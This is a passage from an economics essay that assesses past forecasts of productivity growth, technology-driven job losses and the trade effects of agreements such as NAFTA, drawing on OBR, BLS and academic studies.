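Total hours never change, so measured labour productivity moves in line with measured output. Both fall by a tenth in year 1 and grow at about twice the true rate in years 3 and 4, although the firm never became less productive. Measured TFP has a further error in the later years, because statisticians see 15 more units of goods from the same labour and the same recorded capital. They attribute the whole gain to TFP, even though it took 25 hours a week of redesign spread over three years.

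In year 2, the firm still uses a tenth of its hours for uncounted work, but measured growth is exactly right. This is because unmeasured investment distorts the growth figure only while its share of output is changing.

### Waiting for a recovery in Britain

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) repeatedly forecast that productivity growth would return towards its earlier rate. The OBR, founded in 2010, produces the independent forecasts that UK governments use to plan their budgets. UK productivity grew by 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, but by only 0.6% from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025). The OBR concedes in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* that its successive forecasts were too optimistic, and over about ten years it lowered its assumption for annual growth from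 roughly 2.2% to 1¼%.

The OBR made its largest single cut in November 2017, when it lowered its forecast by half a percentage point, with productivity growth now expected to reach 1.2% after five years. Its long-term projections still assumed that growth would return to 2.0% from 2030–31, according to the OBR's *Productivity growth long term*. *The Missing Link*, a note from the British economic research institute NIESR, attributes the errors largely to this expectation that growth would return to its average. More recently, the OBR settled on a rate about halfway between the pre-crisis 2.2% and the post-crisis 0.5%, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025).

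At the start of 2020, assuming that productivity growth would stay at the previous decade's 0.6% would have been more accurate than using the OBR's 1.2%. Over the next five years, the first figure would have been 0.2 percentage points too high and the second 0.8 points too high. The comparison is a little harsh, since the OBR expected growth to reach 1.2% only gradually, and a pandemic and an energy crisis got in the way. The OBR's *Post-crisis revisions to potential output and productivity in the UK and US* shows that productivity had also fallen short of official forecasts in the United States.

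The OBR also had poor data. *Why productivity growth is important* (2025), a post on the physicist's blog Soft Machines, shows that a line with a single bend fits the British figures well, with growth falling from 2.1% to 0.48% around the start of 2005. The bend is clear after twenty years, but forecasters in 2010 had only a few years of later data, most of them distorted by the financial crisis. After the pandemic, early official figures seemed to show productivity rising towards the OBR's assumption, but later revisions removed most of the improvement. Recent growth is also disputed. The Resolution Foundation used tax records to correct the count of hours worked and estimated that productivity grew by 1.6% in the year to mid-2025, though it still thought the OBR should cut its forecast.

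In November 2025 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) cut its forecast of productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%. It reasoned that weakness lasting this long was unlikely to be temporary, and that world trade, which had helped growth before 2008, was now likely to slow it. Like the earlier forecasts, the new one has growth rising, from 0.3% in 2024 to 1.0% in 2030, and it was at the top of the range of outside forecasts. The OBR expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points to growth by the fifth year, less than computers added before 2008. It estimates that if productivity growth reached 1.5% rather than 1.0%, the government's surplus on day-to-day spending in 2029–30 would be £59 billion, compared with £22 billion in the main forecast.

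The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) evaluates earlier forecasts of the 2024–25 financial year, mostly for GDP, inflation and borrowing. In March 2023 the OBR forecast total growth of 2.3% over two years, but the economy grew by 1.6%. Employment was slightly higher than forecast, which suggests that output per worker fell short by more than GDP did. A year later, the OBR's growth forecast for 2024–25 was too low, at 1.2% compared with an outcome of 1.5%.

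For the longest forecast, the OBR used a July 2020 scenario, and GDP ended up broadly in line with it. But the OBR also notes that immigration had been much higher than expected, which added workers. A GDP forecast can therefore look accurate because an unexpected rise in the workforce offset a shortfall in productivity, so judging whether the OBR has fixed its problem with forecasting productivity requires assessing those forecasts separately.

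### The bet

Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have disagreed for years about the future of US productivity. Gordon argues that growth may be coming to a halt, while Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise it. *The coming productivity growth* (irvingwb, 2021) describes a bet between them, which Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

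They chose a fair threshold for the bet. Gordon pointed out that productivity growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so the rate would have to rise by more than 60% for Brynjolfsson to win. But the components of the official BLS projection for 2020–30 add up to about 1.7%, which is closer to the threshold.

Brynjolfsson is ahead of Gordon. BLS puts productivity growth at 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. Growth would have to slow to about 1.0% a year over the remaining thirteen quarters to bring the ten-year average down to 1.8%, so a return to the 2007–2019 average of 1.5% would not be enough for Gordon to win.

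Much of the lead seems to date from early in the decade. Figures in The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) appear to show growth to the start of 2026 of 2.1% a year measured from the end of 2019, but only 1.4% from the first quarter of 2021. If that is right, over two-fifths of the total gain came in the first five quarters, when the pandemic closed restaurants and sent office staff home. AEI's *Unhappy 50th anniversary of the Great Stagnation but there's hope* reports that Gordon and Hassan Sayed attributed the early surge entirely to businesses whose employees could work remotely. Gordon had expected the pandemic to help productivity, but by less than it did.

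Brynjolfsson could therefore win the bet without being right about the reason. He has written that the US is moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", according to geekway's newsletter *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The newsletter's author runs an AI advisory company with him. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) were more doubtful, judging in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. The terms of the bet don't mention causes, so its result in 2030 will settle who forecast better but do little to resolve the argument about AI.

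### When a delay becomes an excuse

*There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (Axios, 2018) reported that a group of economists including Syverson argued the United States was in the middle of a huge but invisible technological transition, after which productivity growth would return closer to its historical trend. Productivity growth since 2019 has matched the post-war average, so they deserve some credit for predicting the direction. But continued low growth wouldn't have proved them wrong, because the transition could have been taking longer. Messer's commentary *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026) argues that the AI boom won't show up in the data until companies stop cutting costs and start building. This forecast is also hard to disprove, because flat numbers could be taken to mean that companies haven't started building.

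The historical examples also give less reason for patience than they seem to, because people choose technologies that eventually raised productivity, such as electricity and computers. Kahn and Wiener's list also included nuclear excavation, and in 1967 its supporters could equally have asked for patience. An estimate of how often waiting is justified would have to cover all the technologies that experts once considered transformative, including the ones that failed.

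Hidden investment may explain part of the productivity slowdown, but most of the slowdown must have been real, either because the gains had not yet arrived or because they were never going to. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while its share of output is rising, so to hide one percentage point of growth every year for ten years, that share has to rise by about ten percentage points. To account for the whole US shortfall, unmeasured investment would have had to be about $4.2 trillion a year higher by the end of 2019, or around a fifth of GDP, which is hard to believe.

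Better evidence for the delay comes from individual firms. If reorganisation causes the delay, firms that bought computers should gain more over several years than over one, well before the gain is visible nationally. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large US companies from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as an ordinary investment of the same cost, rising to as much as five times that over five to seven years. The data end just before national productivity began to rise quickly, so a forecaster could in principle have used them to predict the acceleration, but the study was not published until the boom was nearly over.

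## How well have experts predicted technology's effect on jobs?

When workers produce more per hour, employers need fewer hours for the same output, so people who expect a technology to raise productivity often expect it to destroy jobs too. In March 1964, a group of American academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machinery would soon produce almost unlimited output with little human labour, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income. US unemployment had averaged more than 5% in every year since 1958, and many people blamed machines.

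A national commission on automation concluded in 1966 that machines did eliminate particular jobs, but that weak demand for goods and services explained why so many people were out of work. By 1969, tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War had raised demand, and unemployment had fallen to 3.5%. This fits the commission's diagnosis, although a single episode can't prove it.

The commission also published BLS job projections for 1975. Rosenthal (1999) later evaluated them in *The quality of BLS projections*. BLS had expected employment to grow by 33% between 1960 and 1975, and it grew by 31%. Professional and technical jobs grew by 73%, exactly as projected. Farm jobs fell by 43%, more than the projected 38%. The largest error among the broad groups was for machine operators and labourers, whose numbers grew by 11% instead of the projected 18%.

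Some early forecasts about computers correctly predicted the kind of change but not when it would happen. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would take over routine office work, as Osborne and Frey recall in *Automation and the future of work* (2018), but he did not say when. Clerical employment grew by 57% from 1960 to 1975 and by another 27% during the 1980s. The share of Americans in office and administrative jobs has clearly shrunk only since 2000, about forty years after Simon's forecast, as Atalay shows in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020). In 1965 Simon made a bolder forecast with a date, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and it was wrong.

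### The official projections

BLS now projects employment ten years ahead for several hundred occupations. Its economists first project the size of the labour force and the economy, then what each industry will produce and how many workers it will need. Finally, they divide each industry's workers among occupations. In 2019, for example, 25.8% of workers in scheduled air transport were flight attendants. If BLS expected that industry to employ 10% more people with the same mix of jobs, it would project 10% more flight attendants there. Analysts use their judgement to adjust the mix where they expect a new technology to change it.

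BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that the agency correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86% of the time. But 18 of the 22 broad groups grew, so someone who predicted growth for every group would still have been right 82% of the time. BLS also projected average growth of 6.5%, about half the actual 12.9%. It attributes part of the error to the long recovery from the 2007–09 recession and the later recovery from the pandemic, because its method assumes steady growth and full employment in the final year.

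Total job growth depends heavily on the business cycle, so each occupation's share of all jobs is a better guide to whether BLS foresaw the effects of technology. BLS compares its projections with a naive benchmark in which every occupation keeps its starting share. For both forecasts, it adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares, in percentage points, and the forecast with the lower total is more accurate.

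| Period | Average growth projected (%) | Average growth, actual (%) | BLS's error, detailed occupations | Naive benchmark's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 19.6 | 21.1 |

The earlier rows come from BLS's scorecard for 2008–18 and its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012–22. These totals count each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation that has too many and once in the one that has too few. After halving, BLS's latest round put about 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation, compared with 10.6% for the benchmark. Since the benchmark assumes that the job mix never changes, its error also measures how much the mix changed. BLS's error was 7% lower than the benchmark's in the latest round and only 4% lower in the round before.

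BLS did best on groups that had already been shrinking for years. In 2014–24 its error for factory production jobs was 0.29 points, against 0.84 for the benchmark, and it also beat the benchmark comfortably on office work. For computer and mathematical jobs, its error was only about a quarter smaller than the benchmark's. Forecasts for single occupations can be much less accurate. Atalay notes that in 2010 BLS projected 7% more telemarketers over the decade, but their number fell by almost half. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, gives the opposite example of data scientists, whose number grew by 553% against a projected 23%. Some of that growth may be relabelling, because the official list of occupations gave data scientists their own category only in 2018.

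The projections have not obviously improved over time, despite better data and more elaborate models. Rosenthal compared four rounds and found that BLS got the direction of change right for 84% of detailed occupations in 1960–75, 78% in 1970–80, 81% in 1980–90 and 72% in 1984–95. The comparison is rough because job categories changed, and only 19% of the occupations projected for 1980–90 could be checked. In the 1984–95 round, BLS got the direction wrong for 96 occupations, 80 of which shrank when it had expected growth. Rosenthal suspected that analysts were reluctant to project declines. They projected declines for only 39 occupations in that round, compared with 125 in the 1996–2006 round.

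BLS's careers guide presented these projections as bands such as "faster than average". According to BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003), 87 of 338 occupations landed in the band BLS had projected for 1988–2000, and 12 were five bands away. Some large misses had causes other than technology. BLS once projected fewer college teachers for the 1980s because there would be fewer people aged 18 to 24, but colleges recruited older students and a larger share of young people, and the number of teachers rose.

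The economist Maxim Massenkoff tested the careers guide over a much longer period in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?* The main results, as reported in The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), cover outlooks published from the 1940s to the 1990s. The third of occupations with the most favourable outlooks grew by 57% over the next two decades, and the third with the least favourable by 12%, so a student who followed the guide would usually have done well. But simply extending past trends would have achieved most of that accuracy. Massenkoff told the programme that the guide beat simple trends by "a little bit". In a March 2026 report for the AI company Anthropic, where Massenkoff now works, Massenkoff and Peter McCrory were more critical, writing that official forecasts "added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation of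 past trends".

Projecting past trends forward works well because occupations usually change slowly. The guide correctly predicted some changes from their causes, such as more vets as families moved to suburbs with room for a dog. But in the 1940s it underestimated the decline of telegraph operators, which it said would probably not be sharp enough to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs.

### Forty-seven per cent

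The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne first released their measure of jobs' exposure to automation in 2013, and estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk. That became perhaps the best-known number in the debate about technology and work, and newspapers often presented it as a forecast of mass unemployment.

Frey and Osborne began by having machine-learning experts read descriptions of the tasks in 70 occupations and label each occupation as automatable or not. They took the same occupations' scores for things like originality, negotiation and caring for others from O*NET, a US government database built from surveys of workers. An algorithm learned which scores went with which label, then used the scores to estimate each of the study's 702 occupations' probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne called any occupation above 0.7 high risk and added up the jobs in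 those occupations.

Experts never labelled 632 of the 702 occupations. The probability given for each of these is, in effect, the chance that the experts would have called the job automatable, not the chance that it will disappear. Osborne and Frey were pleased when the algorithm disagreed with the experts. The experts had labelled waiters as safe from automation, but the algorithm rated them as automatable. In 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote that Eatsa, a new restaurant chain without waiters, had proved the algorithm right, but Eatsa closed its last restaurants the following year.

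Other researchers started from the same 70 labels and got much lower figures. A group at Mannheim put the share of jobs at high risk at 9%, and the OECD put it at 14%. Both used surveys of individual workers, because two people with the same job title may do different things. Osborne and Frey replied that truck drivers' work does not vary nearly enough to explain a gap between 14% and 47%, and that firms simplify work to suit a machine once it exists. They also pointed out that their model was better than the OECD's at predicting labels hidden from it. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it only tests agreement with the experts who labelled the occupations. If those experts misjudged the 70 occupations, all three studies share the mistake. The results also depend heavily on the cut-off for high risk. The OECD put another 32% of jobs between 50% and 70%, so with a cut-off of 50% its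 figure would have been 46%.

Osborne and Frey were accused of predicting an employment apocalypse, and answered that their study "wasn't even a prediction". It estimated what machines could do, over an unspecified number of years. They are right that the 47% is an estimate of exposure, but the 2013 paper also mentioned a decade or two as a possible horizon, and careful readers took the figure as a forecast for that period. Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes the scores as probabilities of jobs being lost within that time.

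Exposure estimates can also be wrong about what machines will be able to do. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 3.8% probability of automation, editors 5.5% and mathematicians 4.7%. Microsoft researchers have since ranked all three among the 40 occupations to which AI applies most, based on 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant.

### Testing the scores against employment

Job counts can be used to test the ranking of occupations, but not the headline figure of 47%. If the scores are informative, occupations near the top should have grown more slowly than those near the bottom.

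Atalay found that the scores accounted for 18.5% of the variation in how fast occupations grew between 2010 and 2019, compared with 25.6% for BLS's own projections and only 6.5% for an index of how easily work could move abroad. Together, the scores and BLS's projections accounted for about a third, so the scores contained information that the projections had missed. It is unclear how much of that information was new, because the scores have a correlation of 0.79 with an older measure of how routine a job is, and economists had known for years that routine jobs were in decline.

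In 2021, the OECD ran a similar check on its own risk scores, using data from 21 countries. As the scores implied, employment grew more slowly in high-risk occupations than in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019, but it still grew, by about 6% compared with about 18%.

A more recent test is less convincing than it looks. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51% and of switchboard operators by 47%.

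But Broady and colleagues used only 70 occupations, taken from the two extremes of the Copilot ranking, so most of the labour market is missing. They also took simple averages, in which fashion models count as much as customer service representatives. Employment of fashion models rose by 131%, and without them the average for the high-risk group would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate group. Prosthodontists, a rare kind of dentist, similarly raise the low-risk average, because their number rose by 55%. The period also includes the pandemic, which affected employment in 2020 far more than computers did. Roofers' helpers, classified as high risk, declined by 42% while roofers increased by 5%, and automation seems unlikely to explain either change.

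Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused any of these changes, and they treat exposure scores as a guide to where work will be reorganised.

### The forecast about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

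Both dates have now passed. In 2025 US hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record, and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction.

Hinton's forecast is famous because it failed, and it shows how such predictions can go wrong. He predicted what software would be able to do, which was within his expertise, and went straight from there to advice about how many doctors to train. The right number also depends on how much of a radiologist's day is spent reading scans, who is legally responsible for a missed tumour, and how many more scans doctors will order if scans become quicker to read.

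Hinton's defenders point out that his advice to stop training radiologists could still prove sound for someone's career, since a doctor who began training in 2017 will still be working in the 2040s. By then, though, hospitals that had followed the advice would have been short of radiologists for many years.

### Why saving labour can create jobs

The question about extra scans is about demand, which can greatly affect how many jobs a new technology eliminates. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of a product, and a new machine halves the labour needed for each unit. If sales stay the same, 50 workers lose their jobs. But if the price also halves, customers will buy more.

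How much sales rise when the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in sales for a 1% price cut. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. If each unit also needs half the labour, employment is multiplied by ½ × 2^*e*.

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold after the price halves | Workers needed | Change in employment |
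|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | −29% |
| 1.0 | 200 | 100 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | +41% |

The machine and each worker's exposure to it are the same in every row, so a forecaster who knew exactly what the machine could do would still not know whether employment would rise by two-fifths or fall by almost a third.

The price may also fall by less than the labour requirement, because wages are only one of a firm's costs or because the firm keeps some of the saving as profit. If the price falls by a quarter instead of a half, sales rise only to 154 units, even with an elasticity of 1.5. The firm then needs 77 workers, so employment falls by 23% instead of rising by 41%.

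Farming shows how low elasticity of demand affects jobs over a long period. When food gets cheaper, people do not eat many times as much, and agriculture's share of the US workforce fell from over 40% in 1900 to less than 2% now. Nobody can look up the elasticity for a service that AI is about to make much cheaper, because customers have never faced the new price.

### Tasks, jobs and new kinds of work

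Most jobs consist of several tasks, and technology usually takes over some of them. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* applies this to AI, predicting that it will take over many tasks but perhaps not whole jobs.

The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than people sometimes assume. If software does 40% of the work in an occupation and nothing else changes, 60 people can do what 100 did before. The remaining jobs are still recognisable, but 40 people are out of work. Demand for what they produce would have to rise by two-thirds to keep all 100 employed.

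The effect on employment also depends on which tasks the software takes. The Anthropic report cites a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's tasks depend on one another so closely that employment may not respond until AI has reached all of them. If most jobs work this way, a forecaster could see exposure to AI rise for years with no visible effect on employment and wrongly conclude that none would come. The report also cites a study by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, which finds that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that the effect is weaker when only a few of their tasks are exposed.

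A list of automatable tasks also leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe technology as displacing workers from old tasks while creating new ones in which people have the advantage, so the net effect on jobs depends on which happens faster. About six in ten US jobs today are in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940, according to SciTechDaily's account of research by David Autor and colleagues. Some of the new work came from technology and some from changing tastes. MIT News, reporting the same research, notes that "tattooers" entered the census list of occupations in 1950 and "hypnotherapists" in 1980.

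Forecasters in 1940 could have named many of the jobs that machines would take, but they could hardly have named the jobs that replaced them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has the same difficulty today. Sarah Mattson, an economist there, told The Indicator that economists can't use historical data to project a trend that hasn't yet appeared in it, such as AI. Her team instead uses judgement to adjust the figures.

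This gap makes forecasts of job losses too gloomy if new work keeps appearing as fast as it used to. But that pace may not continue, and the new work may not suit the people who lost their jobs. From 1940 to about 1980, much of the new work was in middle-income factory and office jobs. Since then, most of it has been in specialised professional work or low-paid services. Autor suggested in 2022 that digital technologies may no longer be creating new tasks as fast as before.

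## How well have models predicted the results of trade deals and other policies?

Economists struggle to forecast trade in products that countries don't yet sell to each other, just as they struggle to forecast employment in jobs that don't yet exist. Governments considering a trade deal usually want to know which industries will gain and which will lose. Since the 1980s, most answers have come from general equilibrium models, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in all markets at once. In 1992, a US government agency held a conference on the planned North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Ten of the twelve studies presented there used such models, according to *Improving the Analysis of Trade Policy* (Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach, 2018).

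### How a trade model is built

The economist starts with the accounts of a single base year, which record what each industry bought from every other industry, what households bought, and what crossed each border at what tariff. The economist then calibrates the model, which means choosing its parameters so that it reproduces the base year. A perfect match with that year is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

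Trade needs a further assumption, because countries import and export the same kinds of goods. Modellers usually follow the economist Paul Armington and treat German cars and Japanese cars as different products. Each country's version then has a weight, taken from its share of spending in the base year, and an elasticity σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between versions when prices change. With base-year prices set to 1, the formula is:

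new share = weight × price^(1−σ) ÷ the sum of the same term for all versions

To forecast a trade deal, the economist removes the tariff and solves for the new prices and quantities. Suppose a 10% tariff disappears, so that the imported version's price falls from 1 to 1/1.1, and nothing else changes. (A full model would also work out the effects on wages and other prices.)

| Import's share of spending before | Share after, σ = 3 | Share after, σ = 8 |
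|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.2% | 32.8% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row would stay at zero for any tariff cut and any elasticity, because the weight is zero. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016) explain in *Quantitative Trade Models* that standard models attribute a country's preference for domestic goods to tastes and production methods. Mexicans may have bought no Canadian scissors because the tariff was too high or because no Canadian firm had found a distributor, but a calibrated model would treat either case as a permanent lack of interest in the product.

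In practice, modellers combine thousands of products into a few dozen industries, and few of those industries start with no trade. But a model built this way cannot predict that an industry full of barely traded products might grow faster than the rest.

### The forecasts for NAFTA

Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, checked three of the most prominent models of NAFTA, which took effect in 1994, and found that they had "drastically underestimated" its effect on trade. Shikher, in *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA*, compared the forecasts of one of them, built by Brown, Deardorff and Stern, with the outcomes and with the results of a newer model that he ran afterwards on data from 1989. The table gives percentage changes in each country's total trade, relative to its GDP.

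| Trade | Actual, 1989–2008 | Brown, Deardorff and Stern | Shikher's later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 66.7 | 4.3 | 45.4 |
| Canadian imports | 58.2 | 4.2 | 37.1 |
| Mexican exports | 120.3 | 50.8 | 130.4 |
| Mexican imports | 64.2 | 34.0 | 58.3 |
| US exports | 39.2 | 2.9 | 24.0 |
| US imports | 46.2 | 2.3 | 17.5 |

The older model correctly predicted that Mexico's trade would change most, but its other figures were far too small. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the forecasts covered only NAFTA's effects, while the actual figures include everything else that affected trade over 19 years, such as the growth of imports from China. Even a perfect forecast of NAFTA's effect should have been lower than the actual figures.

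The forecasts by industry are harder to excuse. A third model, by Horacio Sobarzo, forecast Mexico's imports from its two partners in 21 industries. Figures in Kehoe's *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms* show a correlation of −0.12 between Sobarzo's forecasts and actual growth from 1989 to 2009. Imports grew most in tobacco, chemicals, beverages, rubber, textiles and food, and the model had predicted a fall in all six. It predicted falls in nine industries altogether, but only petroleum imports fell.

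Kehoe, who had worked on this model, blames the way such models infer what each country is good at producing. They rely on what it already exports while the trade barriers are still in place.

The models did better at predicting how much richer NAFTA would make each country, the question that mattered most to many economists. Kehoe and Kehoe report in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* that four teams' models put the gain at 2–5% of GDP for Mexico and about 0.1% for the United States. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015) note in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* that later studies also generally found small effects on welfare and employment.

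### Spain's tax reform

Kehoe's favourite counterexample is a model of Spain, which joined the European Community in 1986 and replaced a complicated set of sales taxes with a value-added tax. Kehoe, Polo and Sancho (1995), who had helped to build the model, concluded in *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model* that it had performed well, particularly once they added other shocks that hit Spain that year.

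*The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe 2014) shows how much the model's accuracy depended on including the year's drought and fall in oil prices. When the model included only the tax changes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in nine groups of consumer prices was −0.08. It predicted that food prices would fall by 2.3%, for example, but they rose by 1.8%. Adding the two shocks raised the correlation to 0.94. But the shocks without the tax reform gave 0.87, so most of the success on prices came from information that nobody had when the reform was planned.

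The model did much better on public finances, which it was built to analyze. Using the tax changes alone, it predicted that revenue from indirect taxes would rise by 3.3% of GDP, and the actual rise was 2.4%. Across five categories of revenue, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.99. This is a real success, but five categories make a small test, and the test concerns domestic taxes. A tax reform changes the prices of things people already buy, so a model calibrated to existing purchases leaves out much less than it would for a trade deal.

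### Products that countries hardly traded

Kehoe and Ruhl (2004) found that goods making up only 10% of trade before a liberalisation could make up as much as 40% afterwards. This suggested a simple way to improve the forecasts, which Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl (2015) tested in *Using the new products margin to predict the industry-level impact*. They ranked products by how much two countries traded them before the deal, and took the least-traded ones until these added up to a tenth of all trade. For Canada's exports to Mexico, this group contained about 1,300 of some 1,850 products. They predicted that trade would grow most in the industries with the largest share of these products.

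This raised the correlation for Mexico's imports under NAFTA from −0.12 to 0.47. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach later tried the method on four newer deals and compared it with the standard model of the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), a research network whose model and data many governments use. Each figure is the correlation between predicted and actual changes in trade by industry from 2002 to 2015.

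| Exports | GTAP model | Share of little-traded products |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to United States | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| United States to Chile | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to United States | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China to Chile | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile to China | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China to New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.49 |

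A single number per industry predicted trade more accurately than the full model in all eight cases. The researchers left out US petroleum exports to Chile, which rose from 1.9% to 33.6% of the total. Fracking caused that rise and tariffs had little to do with it, so no trade model could have predicted it from the text of the agreement.

The method's predictions can correlate well with actual growth if they put industries in the right order, even when the sizes are badly wrong. It predicted that Canada's exports of metal products to Mexico would grow by 238%, and they grew by 2,699%. The method, which Kehoe calls "atheoretical", also doesn't explain why little-traded products take off, so a government can't use it to judge whether consumers will be better off. Kehoe and his co-authors suggest building marketing costs into the standard models, since a firm with few foreign customers can add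 more of them at low cost.

### Were the models or the inputs at fault?

Predictions from Shikher's later model, which allows producers within an industry to differ in productivity, had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in import shares by industry, compared with 0.31 for Brown, Deardorff and Stern's model. When he lowered his model's elasticity from 8.28 to 3, about the value in the older model, the average predicted change in import shares fell from 43% to 10%, against an actual 36%, but the correlation fell only to 0.87. The low elasticity could therefore explain much of the older model's error in the size of the changes. Among the causes he found for its error in ranking industries, the largest was its data on non-tariff barriers, such as quotas.

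Fox and colleagues then ran the standard GTAP model on pre-NAFTA data, and it too did far better than the original forecasts. With all its elasticities set to 8, the correlation by industry was 0.9. That result is hard to reconcile with the same model's average correlation of zero for the four newer deals.

The results differ partly because the two groups measured different things. Fox and colleagues used each partner's share of an industry's imports, which removes any growth common to all suppliers, whereas Kehoe's group used growth in trade itself. Fox and colleagues also left out trade between Canada and Mexico when they calculated the 0.9. That trade is only about 1% of the NAFTA total, but it started small and grew fast, and these models fail to predict that kind of growth. Their figures for non-tariff barriers date from 1999–2001, so nobody could have used them in 1993. Fox and both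 colleagues worked for the US International Trade Commission, which relies on such models.

Kehoe and colleagues also compared the NAFTA results of another newer model, by Caliendo and Parro, with actual growth in trade and found an average correlation of −0.01. The correlation was 0.54 for US exports to Mexico and −0.68 for Mexican exports to Canada. The newer models probably forecast large, established trade flows better than the older ones did, but they have not yet been shown to forecast small ones.

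### The agreement with South Korea

In 2007 the US International Trade Commission forecast the effects of a trade agreement with South Korea, which took effect in 2012. In *Trade and Jobs*, Rosnick and Baker (2016) compared the forecasts for 38 industries with what followed. They work for the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, and wrote the paper to cast doubt on similar forecasts for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a larger deal then awaiting a vote in Congress.

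They found no relationship between the predicted and actual changes in US exports. They concluded the same about imports, but their results there are less clear. In one of their four statistical tests, imports rose more where the Commission had expected them to, and the relationship was statistically significant.

Rosnick and Baker's measure of "actual" changes is also shaky. They assumed that each industry's growth between 2006–08 and 2009–11 would have continued without the agreement, and counted any departure from that trend as the agreement's effect. Those years include the worst recession since the 1930s, so the trends are a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. The US trade deficit with South Korea more than doubled, from $13.2 billion in 2011 to $28.3 billion in 2015, and the Commission's model excluded any such effect on total demand by assumption. Rosnick and Baker concede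 that the agreement may not have caused the rise. Their results agree with Kehoe's but provide little additional support for them.

### The China shock

Standard trade models also assume that workers who lose their jobs find others, so total employment doesn't change. In the 1990s most economists thought this was roughly true after a few years. Blanchard and Katz (1992) had found in *Regional Evolutions* that when a US state lost jobs, its unemployment rate returned to normal within about six years, mainly because people moved away. Krugman (2019) recalled in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization* that economists had studied how trade affected broad groups, such as workers without degrees, and had paid too little attention to towns that depended on one industry.

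China's exports to the United States soared after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. A model of tariff cuts could hardly have predicted the surge, because US tariffs on Chinese goods barely changed. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, argue that the risk of a tariff increase fell instead. Congress had voted each year on whether to keep the low tariffs, and in 2000 it agreed to make them permanent. Manufacturing jobs then fell most in the industries where tariffs could have risen most.

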